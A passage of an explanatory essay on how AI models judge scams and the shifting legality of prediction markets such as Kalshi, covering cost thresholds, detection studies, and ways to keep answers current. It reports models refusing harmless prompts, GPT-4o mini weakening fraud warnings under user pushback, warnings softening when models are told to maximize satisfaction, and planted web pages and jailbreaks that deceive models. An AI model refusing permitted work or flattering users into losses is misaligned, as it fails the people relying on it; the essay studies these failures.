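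However, a check is worth advising at some probability only if its cost, *c*, is less than *FM*/(*F* + *M*), which is about 98 here. For the $20 football contract the limit is about 17, so a check that costs 20 is never worthwhile. A bare refusal isn't a substitute for the check, because it leaves the user to guess without any information.

### When the check can fail

The upper limit of 80 percent depends heavily on the assumption that checking will show whether a product is a scam. A customer who tested FTX in 2021 by withdrawing some money would have received it. Some users will also skip the check and pay.

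If one scam in ten still gets the user's money, for either reason, advising a check costs 20 for an honest product and an average of 520 for a scam, or 20 + 500*p* overall. Advising a check then beats endorsement when *p* is above 20/4,500, or 0.44 percent, which is almost the same limit as before. But it beats the accusation only when *p* is below 80/600, or 13 percent. *A New Strategy of Cost-Free Learning in the Class Imbalance Problem* (2013) gives general formulas for cases like this, where the third option's cost depends on the truth, and they produce the same limits.

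At 38 percent, the best answer therefore changes to the accusation, which costs 62, while the check now costs 210. The upper limit moves so far because each missed scam costs 5,000, so missing even a small share of them is expensive.

The wording of the advice matters for the same reason. A user who is told "check the regulator's list before you pay" may skip the check, pay anyway and lose their savings. "Don't pay unless the regulator lists this company" is safer, because a user who never checks the list but remembers not to pay still keeps their money.

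### How often models make each mistake

*Large Language Models Outperform Humans in Fraud Detection* (Powdthavee, 2026) provides the best comparison of models with people. Powdthavee registered his predictions in advance, then asked seven models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, about 12 invented investments in 3,360 conversations. He also asked 1,201 American adults to advise on the same investments. The table shows how often each group endorsed the investments in its first answer.

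| Investments | Models | People |
|---|---|---|
| Three ordinary funds | 44.1% | 78.3% |
| Three risky but legitimate investments | 0.5% | 41.1% |
| Six fraudulent or highly suspicious schemes | 0% | 13–14% |

The models never endorsed a fraud at first, but they also failed to endorse more than half of the ordinary funds. They gave almost no warnings about index funds, so they weren't calling them scams. Powdthavee counted advice to verify the facts or consult a professional as a failure to endorse, so some of these responses were probably the third answer from the calculation.

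Most of the models kept warning when the user pushed back, but GPT-4o mini did not. After one enthusiastic reply, its warnings about the fraudulent schemes dropped by an average of 2.33 points on a scale from 0 to 5. The warnings from Claude and Gemini became slightly stronger.

Many of the frauds were easy to spot, such as a fund that claimed returns of 40 percent a year with almost no volatility. None of the legitimate investments involved crypto, betting or event contracts, while the fraudulent ones included a crypto trading bot and an offshore platform for binary options. A model could do well on this test by distrusting everything that resembles crypto or a bet, and then wrongly warn users against a bitcoin fund or Kalshi. To rule this out, the test would need to pair each fraud with a legitimate investment of the same type.

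Tests on suspicious messages show many more false alarms. *Measuring and Evaluating the Performance of Generative AI Models for Scam Detection* (Topcuoglu, Akhavani and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models from 2023 and 2024 on 2,742 real messages, mostly from Reddit, image searches and paid volunteers. The researchers labelled each message as scam, clean or uncertain, and gave the models a plain instruction to sort them. The best model, from OpenAI, recognized 92 percent of the scams but only 58 percent of the clean messages. Meta's small Llama 3 8B recognized 98.5 percent of the scams but only 1.9 percent of the clean messages. It called about 96 percent of all the messages scams, so a high detection rate alone doesn't show that a model can tell scams from clean messages.

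The models were also bad at withholding a verdict. The "uncertain" label was for messages that even experts could not classify without more information, such as the sender's address. The best model applied it to just 23 percent of them. When Topcuoglu's group asked GPT-4 Turbo to argue both sides before deciding, the share of uncertain messages it recognized rose from 53 to 79 percent, but the share of scams it detected fell from 83 to 64 percent.

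False alarm rates also differ widely between commercial models. In the test reported in *An LLM-based Chain-of-Response Counter-Scam System* (2026), Gemini flagged 351 of 1,426 harmless messages as scams, or 25 percent. Another commercial model flagged 38, or 3 percent.

Newer models still miss some scams. *Read This Paper to Get $50 Million* (2026) tested GPT-5 and several other models on 175,430 scam messages from Reddit. All of them had the most trouble with "wrong number" texts, in which a stranger pretends to have contacted the victim by mistake. These texts often open a long-con investment scam but may not yet contain a false claim about money. The commercial interface also declined to judge 3.5 percent of the messages because of content such as profanity, which a scammer could add to avoid detection.

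Better information can reduce both errors, which moving a threshold cannot do. In a preliminary test in *LLM-Assisted Authentication and Fraud Detection* (2026), ChatGPT-4 wrongly flagged 17.2 percent of legitimate messages and missed 7.3 percent of scams. When it had access to a collection of known scams labelled by their warning signs, those rates fell to 3.5 and 5.8 percent. The scam messages were synthetic, so the improvement may be smaller on real ones.

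### Refusals of harmless requests

A model can also fail a user by refusing a harmless question. *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) tested 21 open models on prompts that were harmful or only sounded harmful. On one benchmark, the models refused between 0.26 and 40.7 percent of the harmless prompts. A model's refusal rate on these prompts had almost no correlation with how often it produced harmful content (*r* = −0.03). Airavata, an Indian model, refused 40.7 percent of the harmless prompts and still gave harmful answers to 11.7 percent of the harmful ones. Qwen 2.5 7B refused 0.8 percent of the harmless prompts and gave harmful answers to 0.16 percent of the harmful ones.

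A developer can therefore make a model safe without causing many needless refusals. But these prompts mostly concerned hate speech and other sensitive subjects, so the results may not carry over to questions about betting.

*LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Refuse More* (2026) reports that four small open models refused more harmless requests when the user claimed a professional legal reason for asking. A compliance officer who mentions their job when asking how a token fraud works might also be more likely to be refused.

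### What the sum leaves out

The calculation treats each answer separately, but a model can repeat one mistake to many people. Lloyds Bank estimates that more than 28 million British adults used chatbots for financial guidance in a year, according to Raconteur's *Investors warned over inaccurate AI guidance*. A human adviser who wrongly distrusts an exchange drives away a few customers. A popular model that makes the same mistake could put the exchange out of business, so its loss may be much larger than the number of answers multiplied by 100. Repetition also helps fraudsters, who can keep rewriting a website until a model endorses it and then use that version on everyone.

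Frequent false alarms can make people ignore the true ones. If one product in 100 is a scam and a model has Gemini's 25 percent false alarm rate, at least 96 percent of its scam accusations would be wrong. Most of the gambling classifier's blocks were mistakes for the same reason. Powdthavee warns that investors may get used to such alerts, though he did not test this. If they do, each false alarm also makes them more likely to miss a real scam.

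The costs are different for someone who has already paid. The model's answer can't undo the payment, so *M* covers only what they might still send and any chance of recovery they lose by waiting. A false alarm might make them withdraw from an honest platform, which often costs little, although selling an event contract early can lock in a loss. Advice to check before paying comes too late for the first payment, so the model's advice should be to send nothing more, including any "tax" or fee to release their money, and to contact their bank quickly.

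Finally, the company that sets the threshold may not be harmed by either mistake. A broker that runs a chatbot earns money when customers invest. In a follow-up test, Powdthavee told four models to maximize user satisfaction, and their fraud warnings weakened by 0.44 points on the five-point scale, although every answer still included a warning. If defamed firms can sue an AI company more easily than defrauded users can, the company may avoid accusing anyone, even when the evidence is good.

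### The case for treating the errors as equal

At the 2 percent threshold, a model would accuse 50 honest firms for every dishonest one. The honest firms never agreed to be harmed to protect strangers. The figures of 100 and 5,000 are also guesses, and whoever chooses them largely determines the verdict. Most importantly, if a model estimates that a firm is 98 percent likely to be honest but calls it a fraud, it is making a claim that is probably false by its own estimate. If the two errors counted equally, the threshold would be 50 percent, and the model would accuse a firm only when fraud was more likely than not.

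This argument is right about accusations. A model should base its factual claims on evidence, and a user's possible losses are not evidence against the firm. But its advice can still depend on those losses. When the chance of fraud is 2 percent, the model can truthfully say that it has found no sign of fraud and that a customer about to send $5,000 should first look the company up on the regulator's website.

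Equal costs also strengthen the case for checking. If a false alarm costs 5,000 as well, a perfect check is the best answer when the chance of fraud is between 0.4 and 99.6 percent. With the check that misses one scam in ten, the range is 0.44 to 91 percent, compared with 0.44 to 13 percent under the original costs. The two sides therefore disagree mainly about products with a 13 to 91 percent chance of fraud. For most of these, a model can respond that it cannot confirm fraud but that the user should not pay unless an independent source confirms the company's claims. This protects the user's savings without accusing the firm, though an honest firm may still lose some customers.

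## How can a model with fixed training give a verdict that stays correct?

No training method can ensure that a verdict on Kalshi stays correct, because courts and regulators keep changing the law. A developer can still aim for an answer that is correct when the model gives it and that lets the user tell later whether it still applies. The remedies differ in how quickly they take effect and which errors they leave uncorrected.

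### Search filtered by date and place

The German systems that beat ordinary web search showed the model only law in force on the date in the question. Whoever maintains such a collection of laws can add a new rule within hours, without changing the model's weights.

The filter needs a date, and people asking about Kalshi rarely give one. The software can insert today's date if they want to know what they may do now, but the model has to prompt them for the trade date if they are disputing an old trade.

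Supplying the right text can also make a model too cautious. Prior and colleagues report that ChatGPT-5.2 declined to answer 20 of the 84 questions involving several provisions with the similarity-based filter, but none with web search.

Someone also has to build the collection. Germany has no official machine-readable database of past versions of its statutes, so the researchers relied on a private website. A collection for prediction markets would be mostly court orders, and each entry would need to state the place, the type of contract, the minimum age and whether the order is temporary.

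Even filtering by the user's state can be too coarse. On 4 November 2026 a federal judge barred Kalshi from offering sports contracts on the lands of two Californian tribes and told the tribes to supply boundary maps, according to The Block's *Kalshi hit with injunction over sports contracts on California tribal lands* (2026). In Illinois, a federal judge partly granted requests to block the state's licensing rules before anyone had drafted the exact terms, according to ReadWrite's *Kalshi Rehearing*. No filter could have retrieved those terms before they were drafted.

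### Answers that state their date and conditions

A model without a search tool can still give the date of its information. "Kalshi is legal in Nevada" was a defensible summary in the summer of 2025 but is now wrong. "In April 2025 a federal judge stopped Nevada from acting against Kalshi while the company's lawsuit continued" is still true, even though the judge has since lifted the order.

In *KalshiEX, LLC v. Hendrick* (2025), Judge Andrew Gordon of the U.S. District Court for the District of Nevada wrote that federal law allowed Kalshi's sports and election contracts "at this point in time". He had seen no evidence that the CFTC had acted against the sports contracts, and he was deciding only whether Kalshi was likely to win. A model that omits the date and the word "likely" presents a provisional finding as a general rule.

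A model can state the conditions under which its verdict holds, so the user knows what to watch for. For New Jersey, it might add that its answer holds unless the Supreme Court reverses the ruling that protects Kalshi there. This adds one sentence to the answer, and the user can check the condition in a minute.

An answer that states its date can be accurate and still not help the user. Someone in Las Vegas who wants to trade tonight gains little from a correct account of the law in April 2025. The stated date may also be wrong, because the model's information on a subject can be older than its declared cutoff.

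### What OpenAI and Anthropic ask of their models

Companies also publish documents that describe how their models should behave, separate from the usage policies that bind customers. The first version of OpenAI's *Model Spec*, from May 2024, ranked the possible outcomes when a model is unsure, from best to worst: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer. OpenAI also wanted more hedging where a mistake could have serious consequences. A model that, in December 2026, recalls Gordon's order and states it as current law has given a confident wrong answer, the worst outcome in that ranking.

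OpenAI also asked its models not to promote or assist illegal activity. To apply that instruction to a sports contract, a model has to know whether the contract is currently legal in the user's state.

Under the constitution Anthropic published for Claude in January 2026, Claude should express calibrated uncertainty, meaning confidence that matches the evidence, even where that conflicts with the position of an official body. This suits the Kalshi dispute well, because two official bodies, the CFTC and the state of Utah, contradict each other. Claude should also weigh the rule of law among other values. When an activity is legal and endangers only the user, Claude should lean toward respecting the user's choice. That is a sensible approach to betting, but it makes the tone of the advice depend on a legal fact that may have changed since training.

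Both documents state general principles. A developer still has to decide what they imply for an 18-month-old memory of a court order.

### Classifiers that read the current policy

Changing a rule in an ordinary safety classifier means labelling new examples and training again. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* describes two open models, released in October 2025, that work differently. Each time they run, they read the developer's policy, reason about it, and then classify a user's message, a draft answer or a whole conversation. Developers can change the policy whenever they need to, as Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s gpt-oss-safeguard enables developers to build safer AI* notes.

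Suppose a company's policy lets its chatbot help people trade on Kalshi except in Nevada. On 23 November 2026 an employee adds "and Utah". The classifier can apply the new rule to the next request from Salt Lake City without being retrained.

According to Analytics Vidhya's *What is gpt-oss-safeguard?* (2025), the models did better than OpenAI's larger gpt-5-thinking when tested on several policies at once. OpenAI ran the comparison itself, and a good average across policies is little evidence of how well the models classify event contracts, which may count as trading under one policy and gambling under another. OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) lists jailbreaks (prompts designed to defeat safeguards) and "hallucinated chains of thought" among the safety challenges. A reviewer therefore can't assume that a classifier's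 stated reasons come from the policy.

The larger weakness is that a policy, like a model, can go out of date. If nobody adds Utah to the policy, the classifier will keep applying the old rule. A classifier can also only permit or block a draft, so if it blocks one that wrongly tells a Nevadan that Kalshi's sports contracts are available, the main model still has to write a better one.

### System prompts

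A company can put current facts into the system prompt, which then appears in every new conversation. Covering betting and prediction markets would take 204 entries, one each for sportsbooks, sports contracts, election contracts and other event contracts in each of the 50 states and the District of Columbia. At 30 words each, the list would run to about 6,100 words, and the model would have to process it even in conversations about unrelated topics. A mistake in one entry could mislead every user in that state.

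Giving the model only today's date takes a few words, but models often overlooked a date in the system prompt when they answered questions about Vietnam's provinces. A better option is a standing instruction that stays valid when a court ruling changes the law. It would tell the model to find out where the user is and search for current information before answering whether a betting, crypto or prediction-market product is lawful or available.

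### Retraining and editing

Unlike the other remedies, retraining and editing change the judgment stored in the model. Retraining is slow and expensive, and the new model starts going out of date as soon as its training text ends. A developer retraining on each major Kalshi ruling would have had to start again several times between 1 October and 5 December 2026.

Training a model on the newest law can also erase what it learned about older law, which it still needs for disputes about past events. Prior and colleagues describe a system called LexTempus that tries to avoid this. It leaves the main model unchanged and adds small trainable components, called adapters, when the language of new legal texts differs measurably from that of older ones. A separate program then picks the adapter that best fits each question. Prior and colleagues note that such a system still learns about a new statute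 only after it appears in the training data.

Editing is narrower, because an engineer tries to find and change the weights behind a single fact, such as who heads a company. Kalshi's legal status in Nevada is harder to isolate. After a successful edit, the model should also give new answers about whether a Nevadan can trade on Sunday's game, whether the company is complying with state law, and what Gordon's April order now means. If the edit changes only the sentence the engineer tested, the model's answers will contradict each other.

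### When to look something up

A model that can search has to decide when to search. Suppose a product's legal status changes *r* times a year on average. In a short interval Δ, the chance that nothing changes is about 1 − *r*Δ. Multiplying these chances over *t* years gives *e*^(−*rt*), the chance of no change in that time. With an invented rate of 0.3 changes a year, the chance that a claim still holds after a year and a half is *e*^(−0.45), or about 64 percent.

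Let *H* be the harm from an outdated answer and *s* the burden of a search, including the delay. Searching is worthwhile when the chance of a change, 1 − *e*^(−*rt*), multiplied by *H* is greater than *s*. If an outdated answer is 100 times as bad as a search, the model should search once the chance of a change exceeds 1 percent. The table shows how soon that happens.

| Claim | Changes a year | Chance it still holds after 18 months | Search once the claim is older than |
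|---|---|---|---|
| What the Supreme Court decided in *Murphy* | 0 | 100% | Never |
| New Jersey licenses sportsbooks | 0.02 | 97% | 6 months |
| The SEC doesn't class SOL as a security | 0.3 | 64% | 12 days |
| Kalshi may offer sports contracts in Nevada | 1.2 | 17% | 3 days |

The first three rates are invented. The last is a rough count based on Nevada, where the legal position changed at least twice in the 20 months after Gordon's April 2025 order.

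A claim's age is measured from the model's last reliable information on the subject, which may be earlier than its declared cutoff. If that information is a year older than the cutoff, the 64 percent falls to 47. The calculation also assumes that a search always corrects the error. If a search corrects it only half the time, the 12 days become about 25, still far shorter than the age of any commercial model's training text.

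A model should search before stating the current legal status or availability of a named product if the user might act on the answer. It can rely on memory for past events, definitions and arithmetic. Without a search tool, it should give the date of its information and refer the user to a regularly updated source.

The formula is least reliable when it matters most, because one legal change triggers others. City Journal's *The Coming Supreme Court Showdown Over Prediction Markets* traces the current fight to Kalshi's court victory over election contracts in September 2024. The company moved into sports four months later, and states, tribes and gambling companies mounted serious challenges only after that. On 4 November 2026, the day of the Californian tribal order, Arkansas sued Kalshi and the Ninth Circuit refused to rehear the Nevada case, as Berg (2026) reports in *9th Circ. Won't Rehear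 Kalshi's Nevada Sports Betting Fight*. Eight days later Louisiana won a court order against several platforms, and the CFTC sued Louisiana the next day, according to Exame's *Vitória democrata eleva pressão regulatória sobre mercados de previsão nos EUA* (2026).

Suppose a product's status changes three times in one year out of ten and never in the other nine. The average rate is still 0.3 changes a year, which gives a three-month-old claim a 93 percent chance of being current. During the busy year, the chance is only 47 percent.

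A model's training text doesn't show how much the law changed after the cutoff. It may mention a pending appeal, a temporary order or a disagreement between two courts, and any of these is a reason to expect further changes. For instance, ReadWrite's *Kalshi Prediction Markets Face State Gambling Laws* explains that the Sixth Circuit's September ruling settled only whether Kalshi should have protection while its cases continue. When a date is already set, as with New York's hearing on 8 January 2027, an answer can name it as the time to check again.

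### Kalshi in New Jersey, Nevada and Utah

Three people ask the same question on 5 December 2026: "Is Kalshi a scam, and may I use it where I live?" One lives in New Jersey, one in Nevada and one in Utah. A model whose training text ended in mid-2025 and that doesn't search might tell all of them something like this:

> Kalshi is legitimate. The CFTC regulates it, and it is available in all 50 states. Federal courts have ruled that states can't use their gambling laws to shut it down.

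At the cutoff, this was a slightly overconfident summary of the news. Federal judges in Nevada and New Jersey had sided with Kalshi that April, and Gordon's order described the exchange as available nationwide. The model's training data would have included no Utah ruling, because Kalshi didn't sue the state until February 2026, according to Boston 25 News' *Utah charges Kalshi and its founders*.

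| User | What a mid-2025 model remembers | Position on 5 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| New Jersey | A federal trial judge protects Kalshi from the state | An appeals court has upheld that protection, and the state has asked the Supreme Court to reverse it |
| Nevada | A federal trial judge protects Kalshi from the state | Kalshi's sports, election and entertainment contracts are blocked |
| Utah | Nothing specific, so it applies the general claim | Kalshi blocks all users |

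The remembered answer about availability is right only for New Jersey. Nothing in its wording would warn the other two users.

Nevada's position changed in stages. Gordon lifted his own order in November 2025 (Bloomberg Law, *Kalshi Is Subject to Nevada Gaming Regulation, Judge Rules*, 2025). On 3 April 2026 a state judge ruled for the regulator (Nevada Gaming Control Board, 2026), and later that month he gave Kalshi until 4 May to block the disputed contracts. In August the Ninth Circuit refused to let Kalshi restart them, and the company then confirmed that all three kinds were blocked (Levy, *Federal appeals court panel gives Nevada a win in its fight*, 2026). The appeals judges sent the question of election contracts back to the lower court, so the ruling on those could change separately.

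A good answer to the Nevadan deals with legal status, fraud and risk one at a time:

> As of 5 December 2026, you can't trade Kalshi's sports, election or entertainment contracts in Nevada. A state court has barred them, and a federal appeals court has refused to let Kalshi resume them while its case continues. I found no evidence that Kalshi is a scam. It is a federally registered exchange, and a clearinghouse holds both sides' money until the result is known. Its dispute with the states is over whether its contracts are gambling. You can still lose everything you put into a contract, and the other side may be a professional trading firm. If you pay 40 cents, the event has to happen more than 40 percent of the time for you to come out ahead after fees.

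The description of the clearinghouse comes from Gordon's order. The warning about professional firms is based on Susquehanna's role as a market maker on Kalshi, which means it continually offers to trade with other users. Utah added Susquehanna to its civil suit in October.

For the other two users, only the first paragraph has to change. New Jersey's could read:

> As of 5 December 2026, Kalshi is open to adults in New Jersey. A federal appeals court ruled in April that the state probably can't enforce its gambling laws against Kalshi's sports contracts. New Jersey has asked the Supreme Court to reverse that ruling, so this answer may need rechecking if the Court takes the case.

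And Utah's:

> Kalshi has blocked users in Utah since 23 November 2026. Utah considers Kalshi's contracts illegal gambling, and federal courts have so far refused to stop the state from enforcing its law. I advise against trying to get around the block. If you still have money in an account, you can ask Kalshi how to withdraw it.

The last piece of advice matters because Kalshi has promised to monitor attempts to reach its service from Utah internet addresses, according to Coin Insider's *Utah Moves to Dismiss 14 Criminal Charges Against Kalshi After Trading Suspension*.

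In Utah, a working app would have been poor evidence that betting on it was legal. KPCW's *Utah ups the ante in Kalshi gambling fight with felony charges* (2026) reports that in September 2026, several weeks after a federal judge ruled against Kalshi there, a state investigator used a Utah internet address to open an account and bet on sports.

Going by where the user lives can also give the wrong answer. The Nevada order refers to "Nevada residents", and DeFi Rate's *Nevada Judge Orders Kalshi to Pause Event Contracts by May 4* points out that who this covers could depend on the address on the account or on where the person is at the time. If a New Jersey resident is spending the weekend in Las Vegas, the model should explain this uncertainty and suggest not trading until they are home.

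### When hedging makes an answer useless

Critics of cautious chatbots could object that these dates and conditions will make the answer hard to find. They would be right about a reply such as "Laws vary by jurisdiction and may change, so consult a qualified professional," which was true in 2017 and will still be true in 2030 but gives the Nevadan nothing to act on.

A qualification is worth including if it could change what the user does. The pending Supreme Court petition is worth mentioning to the user in New Jersey, because the Court's decision could close the exchange there. The user in Utah is already blocked, so the model can leave the petition out until they ask. The history of the Commodity Exchange Act would not change what any of the three users does.

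The model can also remove a condition from its verdict by asking the user about it. Asking which state the user is in takes less space than covering all 50. In New York, the model would also need to know whether the user is under 21 and wants to trade on sports. If the user won't say, the model can give the most important differences, such as that Kalshi is open in New Jersey, closed in Utah and partly closed in Nevada.

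Some hedging protects the company more than the user. If a model has found a clear court order and still writes "it may be illegal", it makes a correct answer less useful, which also counts as a loss in OpenAI's 2024 ranking.

### Marketing, outdated pages and planted pages

Looking things up helps only if the model finds good pages. Kalshi advertises so heavily that Vladeck expects most television viewers to have seen one of its commercials. In December 2025 a Connecticut regulator accused Kalshi, Robinhood and Crypto.com of "deceptively advertising that their services are legal", according to The Daily Upside's *State Regulators Bet on a Legal Difference Between Prediction Markets, Sports Gambling*. Robinhood and Kalshi replied that federal law allows their services.

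Opponents also publish confident claims, even though four appeals courts have reached conflicting results, which suggests that the question is hard, at least for judges. Blaze Media's *Kalshi loses another circuit ruling* (2026) quotes the legal director of the advocacy group Better Markets, who insisted after the Fourth Circuit's ruling that the question wasn't hard.

Honest news reports also go out of date within days. KSL's *Utah AG aims to jail Kalshi co-founders* reports that Kalshi's founders must be booked at the Salt Lake County Jail on 5 December. A model that found this page on 5 December might tell a user that the founders were being booked that day, although Utah had moved to drop the charges in November. Protos' *Supreme Court to decide tax bill for prediction market operators* includes the heading "Supreme Court takes up Nevada prediction market challenge", but the text beneath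 it describes petitions still waiting for responses, due on 7 December. The Court had not agreed to hear any of them.

Planted pages are more dangerous, because someone has written them to deceive and models readily believe what they are shown.

The model's best approach is to choose a source that suits each claim. A court order is the best evidence of what a court decided, and a regulator's register of who holds a licence. A company is usually the best source on where it blocks users, but a poor one on whether it is honest. For a recent event, the model should also search for what happened next, for example by adding "dismissed", "appeal" or "reversed" to the query.

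The CFTC and the Nevada Gaming Control Board are government bodies, but they are also parties to this dispute and not neutral sources, so a model still has to attribute what it finds on their websites.

### What should move and what should hold

A verdict that changes with every ruling looks unprincipled. Gordon protected Kalshi in April 2025 and withdrew the protection seven months later. The Nevada Independent's *Federal judge rules that Kalshi must stop offering prediction contracts in Nevada* reports that he refused similar protection to Crypto.com in between. According to the National Law Review, he lifted the Kalshi order because he now thought the company's reading of the statute was "strained" and would upset decades of state control over gambling. The rulings did not concern how Kalshi treated its customers. If a model's verdict on the company had gone from honest in April to scam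 in November, it would have changed because a judge read a statute differently.

A stance that never changes is no better. If a model has decided that prediction markets are harmless, or that they are all scams, evidence about a particular exchange won't change its answer. To avoid both faults, the model has to connect each part of its verdict to the kind of evidence that bears on it.

| Part of the verdict | What should change it | What should leave it alone |
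|---|---|---|
| Legal status | A ruling, statute or order that takes effect where the user is | A party repeating its legal argument |
| Fraud | Evidence about what the company told customers or did with their money | A court deciding whether the contract is a swap |
| Risk | New fees, different odds, better data on customers' losses | A state issuing or refusing a licence, unless the licence changes the product |
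| Legitimacy | A better argument, or new evidence about harm, fairness or consent | The date on which betting became legal |

The standards in this table should hold even when the findings change. Fraud means the same thing in New Jersey and Utah, and in 2025 and 2026. If auditors found that Kalshi customers' money was missing, a model should revise its view of the exchange's honesty without waiting for a court ruling, even in states where the exchange is legal.

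Advice is harder to assign to one row because it draws on all of them. A user in Utah has a good reason to avoid Kalshi even if Kalshi is honest, because a customer who evades the block may struggle to recover money if something goes wrong. The model can advise against Kalshi more strongly in Utah than in New Jersey, as long as it gives that reason and doesn't present the ban as evidence of a scam.

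A developer can test whether a model keeps these parts separate by comparing its replies about the same exchange in New Jersey and in Utah. The paragraph on legal status should differ, and the advice may too. If the paragraph on fraud is also harsher for Utah, the model is treating the state's ban as evidence about the company's honesty. The developer can then add a search result reporting that the Supreme Court has ruled for Kalshi nationwide. If the model becomes more likely to call the company honest, it is wrongly treating the ruling as evidence of honesty.
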